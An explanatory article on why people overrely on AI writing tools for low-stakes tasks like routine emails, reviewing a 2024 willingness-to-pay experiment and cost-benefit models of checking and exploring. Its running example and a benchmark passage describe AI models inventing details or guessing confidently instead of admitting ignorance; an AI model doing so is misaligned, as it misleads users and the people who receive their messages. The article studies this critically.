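# Overreliance on AI writing assistance in low-stakes tasks, and why users may not explore what the tools can do

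## What it means to rely too much on an AI writing tool

AI writing assistance is help with writing from a large language model, a program that has learnt from large amounts of text to produce new text on request. Overreliance means depending on that help more than serves one's own aims. The standard examples come from medicine and law, where mistakes have serious consequences. Much everyday writing, such as emails, notices and short summaries, has lower stakes. When an AI tool does these tasks passably, people often send what it returns and never find out what else it can do or where it goes wrong. One possible reason is that the result matters so little.

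People often conflate three claims: that low stakes make users rely more on AI writing tools, that low stakes make them explore the tools less, and that relying on a tool weakens users' skills. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the other two.

Suppose an office manager needs to tell a supplier to move Tuesday's delivery to Thursday. She types one line into an AI tool, and it writes three polite paragraphs. The date is right, but the tone is a little grovelling, and the last paragraph says the driver can use the rear entrance as usual, which she never told the tool and which may not be true. She skims the message and sends it.

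### What the tools do and who uses them

Editing assistance corrects or polishes text the user has written, such as by fixing the spelling in an email. Content generation assistance writes new text, often the whole first draft, as when a tool expands one line into three paragraphs. Current tools can do more than either. According to OpenAI's 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the system can research a question online and draft summaries inside the user's email or document editor.

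More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and writing is among its leading uses. People are more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to have it produce something or carry out a task. September figures in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) show that writing is also more common in work messages than in others. Both datasets cover only accounts that individuals manage, not tools that employers provide, so they probably understate office writing.

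United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* summarises a 2025 study in which writing made up 24% of all ChatGPT messages and about 40% of work messages. Two-thirds of the writing requests were to edit, critique or translate text that the user had supplied. The delivery email, written from almost nothing, falls in the remaining third.

Surveys cited in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) found that the share of UK undergraduates using AI in some way rose from 66% in 2024 to 95% in 2026, with 94% using it to support assessed work. Signs of AI use are less common on the open web, where a detection model flagged 9% of a random sample of English-language pages from June 2026 as showing significant signs of AI authorship, according to Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet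 is written with AI*. That sample mixes old pages with new ones, so the share among recent pages is presumably higher.

### Reliance and overreliance

Reliance is using an AI tool's output in one's own work, whether or not that is wise. It is a behavior, unlike trust, which is an attitude. An office manager may think poorly of the tool and still send the email it wrote because the workday is nearly over. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, where they explain that trust guides the intention to rely, but so do other motives, such as saving time or reducing workload.

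*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, gives the usual definition of overreliance as accepting incorrect AI output or delegating a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. Underreliance is the opposite error of rejecting or redoing good output. The hard part of defining overreliance is deciding when delegation is inappropriate, and for everyday writing the sensible standard seems to be the user's own aims. Suppose a manager has an AI tool write an email booking a lorry for Thursday. If she only wanted the lorry to come that day and it does, she has not overrelied on the tool, however little thought she gave the email. She has overrelied on it if the driver spends an hour looking for a way in because the email didn't say the rear entrance was locked.

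Ibrahim and colleagues add that overreliance is typically unintentional. By contrast, someone who knowingly accepts a mediocre draft to save effort may be making a good choice.

### Why open writing is hard to score

Researchers can easily measure reliance when a question has a right answer. A participant answers, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. The experimenter can count how often people switch to the advice or, if the answers are numbers, calculate how far they move towards it. This second measure, the "weight of advice", is the change in the person's answer divided by the gap between the first answer and the advice. Someone who estimates 100, sees an AI estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. To identify overreliance, the experimenter must also check whether the advice was correct. Following wrong advice counts as overreliance, and rejecting correct advice counts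 as underreliance.

Some of this applies to writing if researchers plant mistakes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people think before they accept AI output in writing tasks. Three of its five tasks contained planted errors. The study counted missing an error as overreliance, and needlessly correcting or doubting sound output as underreliance.

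*Tailored to you* (2026) used a looser task. Participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip with the help of twenty AI suggestions, ten of them impossible, and the overreliance score was the number of impossible ones they submitted. But the instructions let people copy as many suggestions as they liked without penalty, so copying all of them may have been a reasonable way to finish. The supposedly impossible uses also include screwing in loose screws, which an unbent paperclip can sometimes do, so even a score based on planted errors depends on someone's judgment of what counts as wrong.

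The date and the rear entrance in the delivery email are either right or wrong, but most of the email can't be judged that way. Whether the tone is too humble, or whether two lines would have worked better than three paragraphs, depends on the supplier and on taste, and a good writer might have kept the draft unchanged. Users can also keep a draft's structure and discard its claims, or the reverse, so it is not obvious what unit of text to count.

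In open-ended writing, researchers can measure adoption, the share of the final text that comes from the AI's output, which they usually estimate from text overlap. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) reserves "overreliance" for contexts where adoption demonstrably does harm. According to the paper, adoption becomes a concern when the writer does not realise how far the AI shaped the text, when it defeats the purpose of the task (as in an essay meant to draw out original reasoning), or when the text misrepresents what the writer thinks. A manager's email about a delivery can be entirely AI text and raise none of these concerns, provided that the manager noticed details such as a sentence about the rear entrance.

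Ibrahim and colleagues instead propose judging reliance by outcomes, so that relying on the tool is appropriate if the user achieves the desired result and overreliance if not. This suits an email better than comparing it with an answer key, but it makes the classification depend partly on luck. A manager who sends every draft unread would count as relying appropriately until an invented detail caused a problem. A manager who used the tool carefully would still count as overrelying if her supplier ignored all emails.

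Hossain and Nawmi give up on a single quantity. Their questionnaire for students sorts reliance into types, according to how much of the thinking the writer keeps and how much of the job the tool gets:

| Type | What the writer does | For the delivery email |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Hands over surface chores and keeps the substance | Has the tool fix the spelling |
| Strategic | Uses the tool for a set purpose and evaluates what it returns | Asks for a draft, then cuts the apology and the rear entrance |
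| Dialogic | Works the text out in a back-and-forth with the tool | Discusses how to put the change to a touchy supplier |
| Dependent | Hands over nearly everything, ideas included | Sends whatever comes back |

The types capture differences that an overlap score would miss. But the answers are self-reported, and students who copy without thinking may not report it accurately.

### Stakes, and what people mistake for them

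A task is low-stakes when the person doing it has little to gain or lose from how well it turns out. In the models that Ibrahim and colleagues review, people's reliance on AI is influenced by the stakes, how likely they think the AI is to be right, and how likely they think they are to be right themselves.

The definition of low stakes covers only the consequences for the person doing the task. Writing a notice is therefore low-stakes if a muddled one wouldn't affect its author, even if it could waste ten minutes for each of forty readers.

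How difficult, enjoyable or urgent a task is tends to vary with its stakes, but these features are separate from the stakes. A one-line email accepting a job matters a great deal but is easy to write. A limerick for a colleague's leaving card is harder, even though little depends on it. The limerick may also be fun, and people who enjoy a task may do it by hand whatever its stakes. Time pressure can rise without the stakes changing. The manager has less time to read the delivery email at ten to five than at noon, but the email is no more important.

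Any of these could change reliance on its own. Welzel and Vincent cite an experiment in which people used less AI-generated content as the tasks moved towards higher-order thinking, which is an effect of difficulty. Their own pilot shows how easily such effects become hard to separate. Participants wrote short, shallow responses when they had a time limit and prompts that asked for brief answers. For the next round, the researchers removed the limit, reworded the prompts and added a small bonus. That was sensible preparation for their main study, but because they changed everything at once, nobody could tell what effect the bonus had. An experiment on stakes has to change only the stakes.

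### Checking and exploring

The manager pressed send after a skim, so she did not properly check the draft, and she did not explore the tool either. Checking means looking for what is wrong or unsuitable in the text. Exploring means spending effort to find out what a tool can do, how best to use it and where it fails. She might have requested a two-line version, pasted in an old email to see whether the tool could match its tone, or asked it a question whose answer she already knew. Checking helps with this email, while exploring helps with later ones, so a person can be diligent about one and neglect the other. Exploring and relying can also go together, since Ibrahim and colleagues list exploring a system's capabilities among the things that can lead people to rely on it.

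Exploring the tools is worth the effort only if they still have limits for a user to discover. They do, and the limits differ a good deal between models. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the AI comparison firm Artificial Analysis, measures factual recall. Its "hallucination rate" is meant to show how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. Of all the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it is the share that the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all.

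In October 2026, two Google models had the lowest rates, Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had rates of 59% and 55% in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Carbon was open only to selected users when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) appeared at the end of October, so not everyone could choose the more cautious tool.

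These rates cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model that got 70 of 100 questions right and had a rate of 59% would have given about 18 wrong answers. A high rate does not mean a model is weak, since only one model answers a larger share of questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra. The test also consists of factual questions, so its results cannot be used to predict how often a routine email will contain an invented detail. Still, someone who had learnt from using one of the Google models that confident answers are usually sound would probably trust GPT-6.2 Astra too much.

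What users learn also goes out of date. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate on an earlier version of the test had dropped from 92% to 51% when GPT-6 Astra arrived.

### Practice, skill loss and missed learning

A person could check every draft and know the tool well, yet not have written an email from scratch in two years. This is an example of what psychologists call cognitive offloading, which means passing mental work to something outside one's head, such as a notebook, a calculator or an AI tool. It is often harmless. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that losing some speed at mental arithmetic to calculators is of little concern, because calculators are very reliable, the skill is narrow and errors usually do little harm. They argue that language models are different because they are less reliable and take over broad abilities, such as writing and judgement, that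 much else depends on. Their argument is about what could happen, and it applies more strongly to essays than to delivery emails, which use a fairly narrow range of writing skills.

The same authors distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, from overdependence, a pattern of letting the system do what one could do oneself. Either can occur without the other. If the manager's drafts are always fine, she never overrelies in the sense that planted-error experiments measure, but she may still lose the skill of writing them herself. The stakes of a single email are also a poor guide to this risk, because a few thousand trivial emails may be most of the writing practice she gets.

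Skill loss is a decline in an ability the person already had, as when someone who wrote crisp emails for fifteen years now struggles to write one unaided. A trainee who has had the tool since the first day faces a different risk, missed learning, which is the failure to gain an ability that practice without the tool would have built.

Showing either skill loss or missed learning requires a test taken without the tool. For skill loss, the manager's score has to fall over time, and by more than the scores of similar people who kept writing for themselves. The trainee may write better every month and still be behind where he would have been without the tool, so showing missed learning requires comparing him with trainees who worked without it. If people who spent an hour writing with AI then do worse on a single test than people who spent the hour writing alone, the most likely reason is that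 the second group got an hour's practice and the first did not.

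## The 2024 experiment that suggested low stakes as a cause

The suggestion that low stakes make people overrely on AI writing tools and explore them less comes from an experiment designed to measure how much pay people would give up for ChatGPT's help. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that participants would give up far more pay for drafting than for editing, although drafting seemed to have more drawbacks. Low stakes were one of three explanations they offered for this finding.

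### The choice participants faced

The researchers recruited 379 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant had up to 45 minutes to write 200 to 250 words. Some wrote an argumentative essay on a statement from the TOEFL English exam, such as the claim that governments should tax junk food more heavily. Others wrote a short story around a prompt, such as someone saying "Let's go for a walk."

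Once they knew their topic, participants chose between writing alone for $3 and writing with ChatGPT for a random amount between $1.50 and $4.50. For 183 participants, ChatGPT was an editor. They wrote the text themselves and could send ChatGPT any passage to polish, but a hidden instruction told it not to write anything new. For the other 196, ChatGPT was the drafter. The software sent it the topic, and participants received a complete first draft. They could then ask for changes, copy whatever they liked into their own text, or write parts themselves.

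Before choosing, everyone watched a two-minute video about the available help. They then had to do the job they had picked, for the pay attached to it. Everyone also received $2 for taking part, and could earn another $2 if other crowd workers rated their text in the top tenth for its topic.

### How choices become a price

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to get something. Asking people for the figure directly is risky because those who don't have to pay can answer carelessly. Li and colleagues used a method from labour economics that infers the figure from choices between jobs. Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, applied it to about 7,000 applicants to a call centre and found that the average applicant would take 8% less pay for the option of working from home.

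One choice reveals little. Someone who takes the ChatGPT job at $2.50 values the help at 50 cents or more, and someone who turns it down values it at less. But if many people choose at many different pay levels, the researchers can estimate how the share choosing ChatGPT rises with the pay. They do this with a probit model, which fits an S-shaped curve to the choices:

Pr(chooses ChatGPT) = Φ(a + bΔw)

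Here Δw is the pay for the ChatGPT job minus the $3 for writing alone. a reflects how attractive the ChatGPT job is when both jobs pay the same, and b reflects how strongly pay sways people. The function Φ converts the result into a probability, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Fitting the model means finding the values of a and b that make people's actual choices most probable.

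The price is the pay difference at which the curve crosses 50%. Since Φ(0) = 0.5, this happens when a + bΔw = 0, or Δw = −a/b. If this value is negative, the median person would accept a/b less pay to have ChatGPT's help.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.85 and b is 1. At equal pay, about 80% of people would choose ChatGPT. If the ChatGPT job paid a dollar less, 44% would. At 85 cents less, people would split evenly, so the price is 85 cents. Some people would give up more than that, and others would want extra pay to use ChatGPT.

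Careless participants distort this estimate less than one might expect. Mas and Pallais estimated that about a quarter of their applicants were not paying attention, and 13% chose a job whose description ended with a statement that it was unavailable. If inattentive people choose at random, half of them pick each job, so they do not move the point at which everyone else splits evenly. They mainly distort estimates of how many people have unusually high or low valuations. Li and colleagues also excluded participants who failed either of two attention checks, one of which asked which job they had chosen.

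Another way to measure willingness to pay is to take bids. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people bid for the chance to use an AI tool to make a diagram. Participants earned 50 cents if the diagram was correct. The computer then drew a random price, and participants bought the use of the tool at that price if they had bid at least as much. The bid determines whether someone buys but not what they pay, so people gain nothing by bidding less than the tool is worth to them. Bids also give researchers an amount for each person, while a job choice gives only a yes or a no.

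Participants had first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. Those who saw it make one error bid 27 cents on average, those who saw three bid 24 cents, and those who saw five bid 21 cents. Willingness to pay therefore depends partly on the errors people have seen a tool make, and Li and colleagues' participants had seen only a short introductory video.

### What the help was worth to them

Participants would give up $0.85 of the $3 fee for drafting and only $0.10 for editing. The gap was much wider for stories than for essays, and writers who were confident in their own ability valued the help less:

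| Texts and writers | Editing | Drafting |
|---|---|---|
| All texts | $0.10 | $0.85 |
| Essays, all writers | $0.17 | $0.45 |
| Essays, less confident writers | $0.26 | $0.68 |
| Essays, more confident writers | $0.08 | $0.17 |
| Stories, all writers | $0.06 | $1.24 |
| Stories, less confident writers | $0.43 | $1.36 |
| Stories, more confident writers | −$0.36 | $1.01 |

The negative price means that confident story writers would have wanted an extra 36 cents to work with ChatGPT as editor. The figures split by confidence are rough because each is based on only about fifty people. The comparisons of drafting with editing and of stories with essays are the most reliable results in the paper, because the researchers randomly assigned both the task and the kind of help.

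The time saved by drafting help was worth less than the 85 cents. Li and colleagues estimated that an average participant would need 13.7 minutes to write alone and 11.3 minutes with the help. Someone who gave up 85 cents for it would therefore earn $11.41 an hour instead of $13.12. At the higher rate, the 2.4 minutes saved are worth about 52 cents. The other 33 cents must have been for other benefits, such as less effort or a better text, or for time that people expected to save but didn't.

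### What came with a ChatGPT draft

After finishing, participants rated their experience on five-point scales. Those who had used ChatGPT to draft their text felt less ownership of it than those who had written alone, by about 1.3 points for essays and 0.75 for stories. Those who had used it to draft essays also enjoyed the work less, felt less able to express themselves, took less pride in the result and thought it less unique.

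People who had used drafting help were also less willing to take responsibility for their text. When asked whether they would accept the blame if critics found misinformation in it, they scored about half a point lower for both essays and stories. For essays, the same was true of invasions of privacy and bias. Oddly, there was no clear difference for plagiarism.

Texts written with drafting help were more alike than texts people had written alone, an effect known as homogenisation. The researchers used software to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how far it was from the other texts on the same topic. The texts written with help were closer together whether the researchers used each text's average distance from all the others or its distance from the nearest one.

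AI drafting also had benefits. Essay writers finished almost four minutes sooner and found the task less taxing, and both essays and stories contained fewer spelling and grammar mistakes. Participants who used it were about as satisfied with the quality of their texts as those who wrote alone.

Editing also reduced mistakes, and in the paper's summary of results it has none of the drawbacks. But in the full results, editing lowered story writers' willingness to take the blame for misinformation by 0.39 points, and drafting lowered it by 0.45. Only the drafting result remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for asking several related questions, which is weak evidence that drafting does more harm in this respect.

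A bigger problem is that participants chose whether to use ChatGPT. Someone who dislikes writing is more likely both to take the drafting job and to report not enjoying it. The researchers adjusted the ratings for age, education, pay, confidence, familiarity with ChatGPT and a few other things, but not for how much people like writing or how much of a hurry they were in. In a second paper based on the same writing exercise, *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024), they acknowledged the difficulty and declined to draw causal conclusions from comparing the ratings of texts written in different ways.

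Comparing people by the pay they were randomly offered, rather than by the job they chose, would have removed much of the bias, because someone offered $4.50 is more likely to take the ChatGPT job whatever their temperament. Some bias could remain, since better pay might itself make people happier with the work. The finding that drafted texts were more alike is easier to believe without this correction, because the starting drafts on each topic came from the same model and the same request.

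### Three explanations for the mismatch

Participants would pay more than eight times as much for AI help with drafting as for help with editing, even though drafting help had more drawbacks. Li and colleagues suggested that what people would pay for the help may not match its "true value".

Participants may not have been wrong to use the AI's draft, since some of the drawbacks do not harm them. A paid worker loses little if their essay on junk food resembles everyone else's, and may not care about feeling that they own it. If they just want to earn about $3 for 15 minutes of work, a draft that lets them do so with less effort serves their aims, and using it is not overreliance.

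Li and colleagues first suggest that people expected too much of ChatGPT. Media coverage had presented it as revolutionary, so people may have paid for abilities it did not have. As evidence, the researchers cite participants' confidence about doing future writing with the same kind of help. People who had used drafting help on a story were more confident than solo writers about essays and other kinds of writing, but not clearly more confident about stories. Perhaps they had discovered the tool's limits in the one area where they had tried it.

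The pattern for essays was similar but much weaker. Confidence about future essays rose by 0.24 points more than among solo writers, which was not statistically significant. Confidence about stories rose by 0.39 points more, which was significant. Given the margins of error, the difference between these two figures is too small to show that people had learnt anything specific about essays.

Some of the prices fit the explanation better. People less familiar with ChatGPT valued its essay drafts at 80 cents, compared with 29 cents among those who knew it better. But the two groups valued its story drafts almost equally, at $1.31 and $1.22. The experiment did not include the obvious test, which was to offer participants the choice again after they had used the tool.

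Another possibility is that people were thinking mainly about time. They would then pay more for help that let them finish sooner, and ignore its effects on the experience and the text. This explains why they valued drafting help more than editing help, but it fits badly with the gap between essays and stories. Drafting help saved almost four minutes on essays, and people would pay 45 cents for it. On stories it saved about a minute and a half, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, yet people would pay $1.24. The explanation works only if people expected to save much more time on stories than they did, so it relies partly on inflated expectations.

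The remaining explanation is low stakes. Li and colleagues thought that when little depends on the text, people "may care less about the undesirable impacts" of drafting help, and so judge it mostly by how much time it saves. People may also over-rely on the tool and have "less motivation to fully explore how to best utilize the AI assistance".

Caring less about the drawbacks could raise the amount people are willing to pay for AI assistance. A failure to explore could not have raised it directly, because participants chose their job before they started using the tool. It might explain why they got so little out of drafting help once they had it. Someone who accepts the first draft will probably feel less ownership of the text than someone who works out how to make the tool write in their own style. Low stakes alone also cannot explain why participants valued drafting help so much more for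 stories, since the stakes were the same for both tasks.

### What the experiment could not show

Li and colleagues conjectured that low stakes were a possible cause, but their 2024 experiment did not test this. A test would have had to make the quality of the text matter more to some participants than to others. In their experiment, pay varied with the job people accepted, not with how well they wrote, and everyone had the same chance of the same bonus. Some later experiments do vary rewards, including the one in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026).

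They expected that people doing more important writing, such as a critical business proposal, would put quality ahead of speed, and so value drafting less and editing more. But they also thought that people with very little confidence in their writing might value drafting more as the stakes rose. If so, higher stakes would make some people rely on AI less and others more, and an average across everyone could hide both effects.

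The bonus may also have led some people to choose drafting because they cared how good the text was. An extra $2 is a lot next to the $5 that a solo writer was sure to receive, although a one-in-ten chance of winning it was worth only about 20 cents on average. In the second paper, raters gave higher marks to texts that people had produced with drafting help. The paper cautions that this may partly reflect who chose that help, but participants might have expected higher marks too. If someone thought that a ChatGPT draft would raise their chance of the bonus from 10% to 30%, that alone would make the draft worth an extra 40 cents.

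Paid crowd workers also have a reason to hurry that has little to do with stakes. Their fee is fixed, so they earn more per hour by finishing sooner. Li and colleagues accept that their participants may have done just enough to get by. They suggest that people who write for its own sake might value drafting less and be keener to find creative ways of steering the tool. Someone writing a poem for fun may spend an evening experimenting even though almost nothing depends on the result, so low stakes don't necessarily reduce people's motivation to explore.

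Some of those who took the solo job may also have used a chatbot of their own. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared two recruitment sites and flagged 8% of 50 Prolific participants as using language models in a short survey, against 83.7% of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk. If the Prolific figure is a fair guide, the problem was probably small in the 2024 experiment. Any such cheating would have made the prices too low, because participants could get a draft from their own chatbot and still keep the full $3.

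The experiment did not measure exploration. The researchers analysed nineteen outcomes and how varied the texts were, but not how many requests people sent to ChatGPT, what they asked for or whether they tried different approaches. They also did not measure adoption, and the texts contained no planted errors that participants could miss. The paper therefore offers no direct evidence that anyone overrelied on ChatGPT.

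Participants had little to gain from exploring. The software wrote the opening request for them, and the editing version could not produce new text. Each person could take part only once, so anything they learnt about getting better drafts would help with only one text in the study. A one-off task might discourage exploration even if a great deal depended on it. The manager who emails suppliers every week has more to gain, because a useful discovery could improve hundreds of emails, even though each one matters little.

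The tool is also long out of date. According to the second paper, the writing exercise used GPT-3.5-turbo. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of models due for retirement, gave that model's shutdown date as October 23, 2026. By November, OpenAI was preparing to retire even GPT-5, a much later model, and recommending GPT-6.1 models in its place. Participants today would get better drafts and know more about what to expect from them, so the dollar figures are a poor guide to what people would pay now.

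Li and colleagues were also unsure how the price would change with experience. People who use such a tool for months might depend on it more and value it more, or they might learn its limits and value it less. Each participant in the experiment wrote only one text, in about 15 minutes.

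## Why low stakes might reduce checking and exploring

Li and colleagues suggested that low stakes might cause both overreliance and too little exploring. Low stakes are a much better explanation for why users don't check the AI's writing than for why they don't explore what the tools can do.

### When a check pays

Checking a draft pays when the chance of a flaw, multiplied by what the flaw would cost, exceeds the cost of checking:

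pL > c

Here p is the chance of a flaw, L is the loss if the text is sent with the flaw, and c is the effort of checking. Both L and c can be measured in minutes.

Suppose the office manager expects 5% of the tool's emails to contain a flaw, and a careful read takes her one minute. If a flaw would lead to 10 minutes of phone calls, she loses an average of half a minute per email by not checking, so she should skip the check. If a flaw would take up 600 minutes, she loses an average of 30 minutes per email by not checking, so she should read every draft. The break-even point is a loss of 20 minutes per flaw. Raising the stakes from 2 minutes to 15 therefore wouldn't change her decision, but raising them from 15 to 25 would.

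This assumes that she catches every flaw when she reads and that fixing them takes no time. If she catches only half the flaws and each takes five minutes to fix, the break-even loss rises to 45 minutes.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives a fuller mathematical model of how a worker decides whether to give a task to an AI and how deeply to check the result. Shallow checks find obvious errors with little effort, while deeper ones take more work, such as consulting an expert. It can therefore make sense to check one part of a draft and not another. The manager can compare the date with her diary in five seconds. For the sentence about the rear entrance, she could ring the supplier, which might take five minutes, or delete it in two seconds.

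A check is also worthless if no result would change what the person does. A manager who will send an email whatever she notices gains nothing from reading it again. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave AI models 74 invented scenarios in which they could pay to test an unreliable partner before relying on it. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of them. In 17 of those, neither available test would have reduced later costs. In another, a test that cost 0.30 reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models bought it. The researchers chose the scenarios, so these proportions don't measure how often people make useless checks in ordinary work.

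People may weigh effort against reward without calculating either explicitly. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is a "strategic choice" rather than an unavoidable weakness of human thinking. They suggest that people compare the effort and rewards of doing the task alone, checking the AI's answer and accepting it unchecked. This would explain why people rarely use a suggested auto-reply for an important email to their boss. In one of their experiments, which used mazes, a larger bonus for correct answers reduced overreliance.

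The effort of checking matters as well as the stakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues expect people to skip checking more often when it takes about as much work as doing the task themselves. Checking a short email could take that much work, since reading three polite paragraphs may take as long as writing two plain lines.

People who don't check AI output give reasons that match each part of the inequality. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 24% of respondents said they checked rarely or not at all. One said that none of their uses were "of sufficient importance", which means a low L. Another found the output "usually pretty accurate", which means a low p. A third used AI to be quick and called checking "an extra step", so c was too high. Only the first reason concerns stakes, so not checking is weak evidence that someone thinks a task is unimportant.

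### Why exploring is different

Suppose the manager could spend 30 minutes finding out how to get shorter, better drafts and then save half a minute per email. If she had only one email to write, she would lose 29.5 minutes. She would break even at 60 emails, and over 200 she would save 100 minutes and come out 70 minutes ahead.

She cannot be sure that there is anything useful to find, however. Exploring pays when

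qgn > F

where q is the chance of finding something useful, g is the gain per task, n is the number of later tasks and F is the time spent exploring. If q is only one in five, the average saving over 200 emails falls to 20 minutes, which does not justify spending 30. She would need a chance of at least 30%.

Exploring can be worthwhile even in the one-in-five case if she can stop early. Suppose 10 minutes of trying things out would tell her whether to spend the other 20. She would then spend 14 minutes on average (10 every time, and another 20 one time in five) to save an average of 20. Committing to the full half-hour would take 30 minutes for the same average saving.

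The inequality does not include the cost of an error. Low stakes can reduce g if the manager wants better text, because a warmer tone is worth less in a delivery email than in a job application. But if she wants to save time, low stakes don't reduce g, because saving half a minute is worth the same whatever the email is about. People also tend to write routine, low-stakes emails most often, which makes n larger.

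Low stakes alone therefore do not explain why someone with hundreds of similar emails still to write would explore too little. There must be another cause, such as judging each task on its own, doubting that there is anything to find, or sticking to a habit.

### What else might hold people back

When users judge each task separately, exploring the tool never seems worth the time. Half an hour of experiments is too long to spend on one email, and the same will be true of the next. The economist Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that people lack the information and computing power to find the best option in most real situations. Planning over a whole sequence of choices is harder still. As a compromise, he suggested that a person could value each choice both for its immediate result and for the position it leaves them in. A manager who did this would value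 what she had learnt about the tool as well as the email she had sent.

Simon's central proposal was that people take the first option they find that is good enough, which he later called satisficing. In his example, someone selling a house decides on an acceptable price, receives offers one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. The seller does not have to work out what they might gain or lose by waiting longer. Similarly, the manager may find that a draft with the right date and a polite tone is good enough for a delivery email, and look no further.

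Satisficing explains why people stop early, but connecting it with stakes requires assuming that people set lower standards when less depends on the result. Standards can also change with experience. Simon thought that when good options are easy to find, people may start to expect more, or they may consider fewer alternatives. Someone whose AI tool usually writes a decent first draft might therefore expect more and experiment, or she might consider fewer alternatives and send the first draft more often.

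John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson's *Paradox of the Active User* (1987) is mainly about habit. It tries to explain why people found office computers hard to learn, and why many stayed mediocre at using them. The paradox is that users were so eager to get their work done that they had little patience for learning about the system, which would have helped them work faster. They kept to procedures they knew, even where new ones would have saved time. They also interpreted unfamiliar software through what they already knew, which helped them start but could mislead them.

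The manager who types one line and sends the result fits this description well, but Carroll and Rosson's explanation does not depend on low stakes. Someone with an important proposal due in an hour has an even stronger reason to stick to a familiar method.

Doubt about an option can also sustain itself. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too. People who have a bad first experience with an option avoid it, so even if it is usually good, they never find out, whereas people who overrate an option keep using it and discover their mistake. Denrell and March offered the effect as another explanation for behaviour that looks like a dislike of risk or change.

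Suppose an AI tool can match the tone of an old email 70% of the time. If everyone tries this once and gives up after a failure, 30% of people will wrongly conclude that it doesn't work. If everyone gives up only after two failures, 9% will. People can also form wrong beliefs without avoiding the tool completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) extended the theory to people who keep using a disappointing option, but less often.

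Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, use the term "learning trap" for a false belief that persists despite extensive experience. They studied a trap caused by selective attention, and people fell into it even when the researchers tried to help them avoid it. Their experiments did not involve writing tools, but a manager who notices only how fast a tool writes her emails could similarly use it for years without learning which requests it handles badly.

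Even users who are too optimistic about AI writing may not discover their mistake. The hot stove theory assumes that people who use an option see how well it works, but a supplier who finds an email grovelling, for example, is unlikely to write back and say so.

An AI draft may also discourage people from looking further because it is already there. A writer who does nothing more has a plausible text instead of a blank page, and that text stands unless the writer rejects it. Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, a working paper on scholarly writing, treats the draft as a default, the option that takes effect if nobody chooses another. Fourie cites a review of 58 studies in which defaults moved choices by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and notes that defaults have less influence on people with strong preferences. Someone writing a low-stakes delivery email, who hardly cares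 how it reads, should therefore be especially likely to accept the draft.

Fourie describes two ways the draft could distort a writer's decisions. It could become a reference point, so the writer prefers later versions that resemble it. It could also appeal to the writer's present bias, the tendency to give immediate effort more weight than later benefits. A patient person keeps working when the expected improvement is greater than the effort, but a present-biased person discounts the improvement before making that comparison and so may stop sooner.

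If that number is 0.7, half an hour of exploring has to save about 43 minutes before the manager will do it. If she has between 60 and 85 emails ahead of her, she will skip exploring even though it would save more time than it takes. With 200 emails, she would explore unless the number were below 0.3. Ordinary present bias therefore explains some missed exploration, but not the cases where people have the most to gain.

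Fourie also warns that stopping early does not prove bias, since a good ready-made draft gives even a rational writer less reason to continue. Nobody has tested these predictions on scholars, the group the paper is about.

### Why low stakes might encourage experiments

There is also a good argument that people should explore more when the stakes are low. Suppose an unusual way of using the tool has a 20% chance of producing a bad email. The average loss from trying it is 2 minutes if a bad email wastes 10 minutes, but 120 minutes if it wastes 600. A sensible person would therefore experiment on the delivery emails and use what they learn on the business proposal.

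People can then learn things from small tasks that are worth far more than the tasks themselves. If the manager discovers that the tool invented a detail about the rear entrance, she will know to look for invented details in a contract. Simon made the general point that trying an option provides information as well as a result, because a creature "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese."

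AI also makes each trial faster. Fourie imagines a scholar with 40 hours to work on an argument. If a new version takes seven hours to write and one to check, she can consider five versions. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, she can consider twenty. Checking still takes an hour per version, so someone who generates twenty versions and reads two has gained much less.

The fact that failure does little harm in low-stakes tasks is a weaker reason to experiment there than it seems, because people can usually delete a bad draft before anyone sees it. Trying an odd request is therefore almost as safe for an important proposal as for a delivery email. Low stakes make an experiment safer mainly when the writer has to send the text to learn something, such as whether a supplier responds better to two lines than to three paragraphs, or when the writer might miss a flaw and send it by accident.

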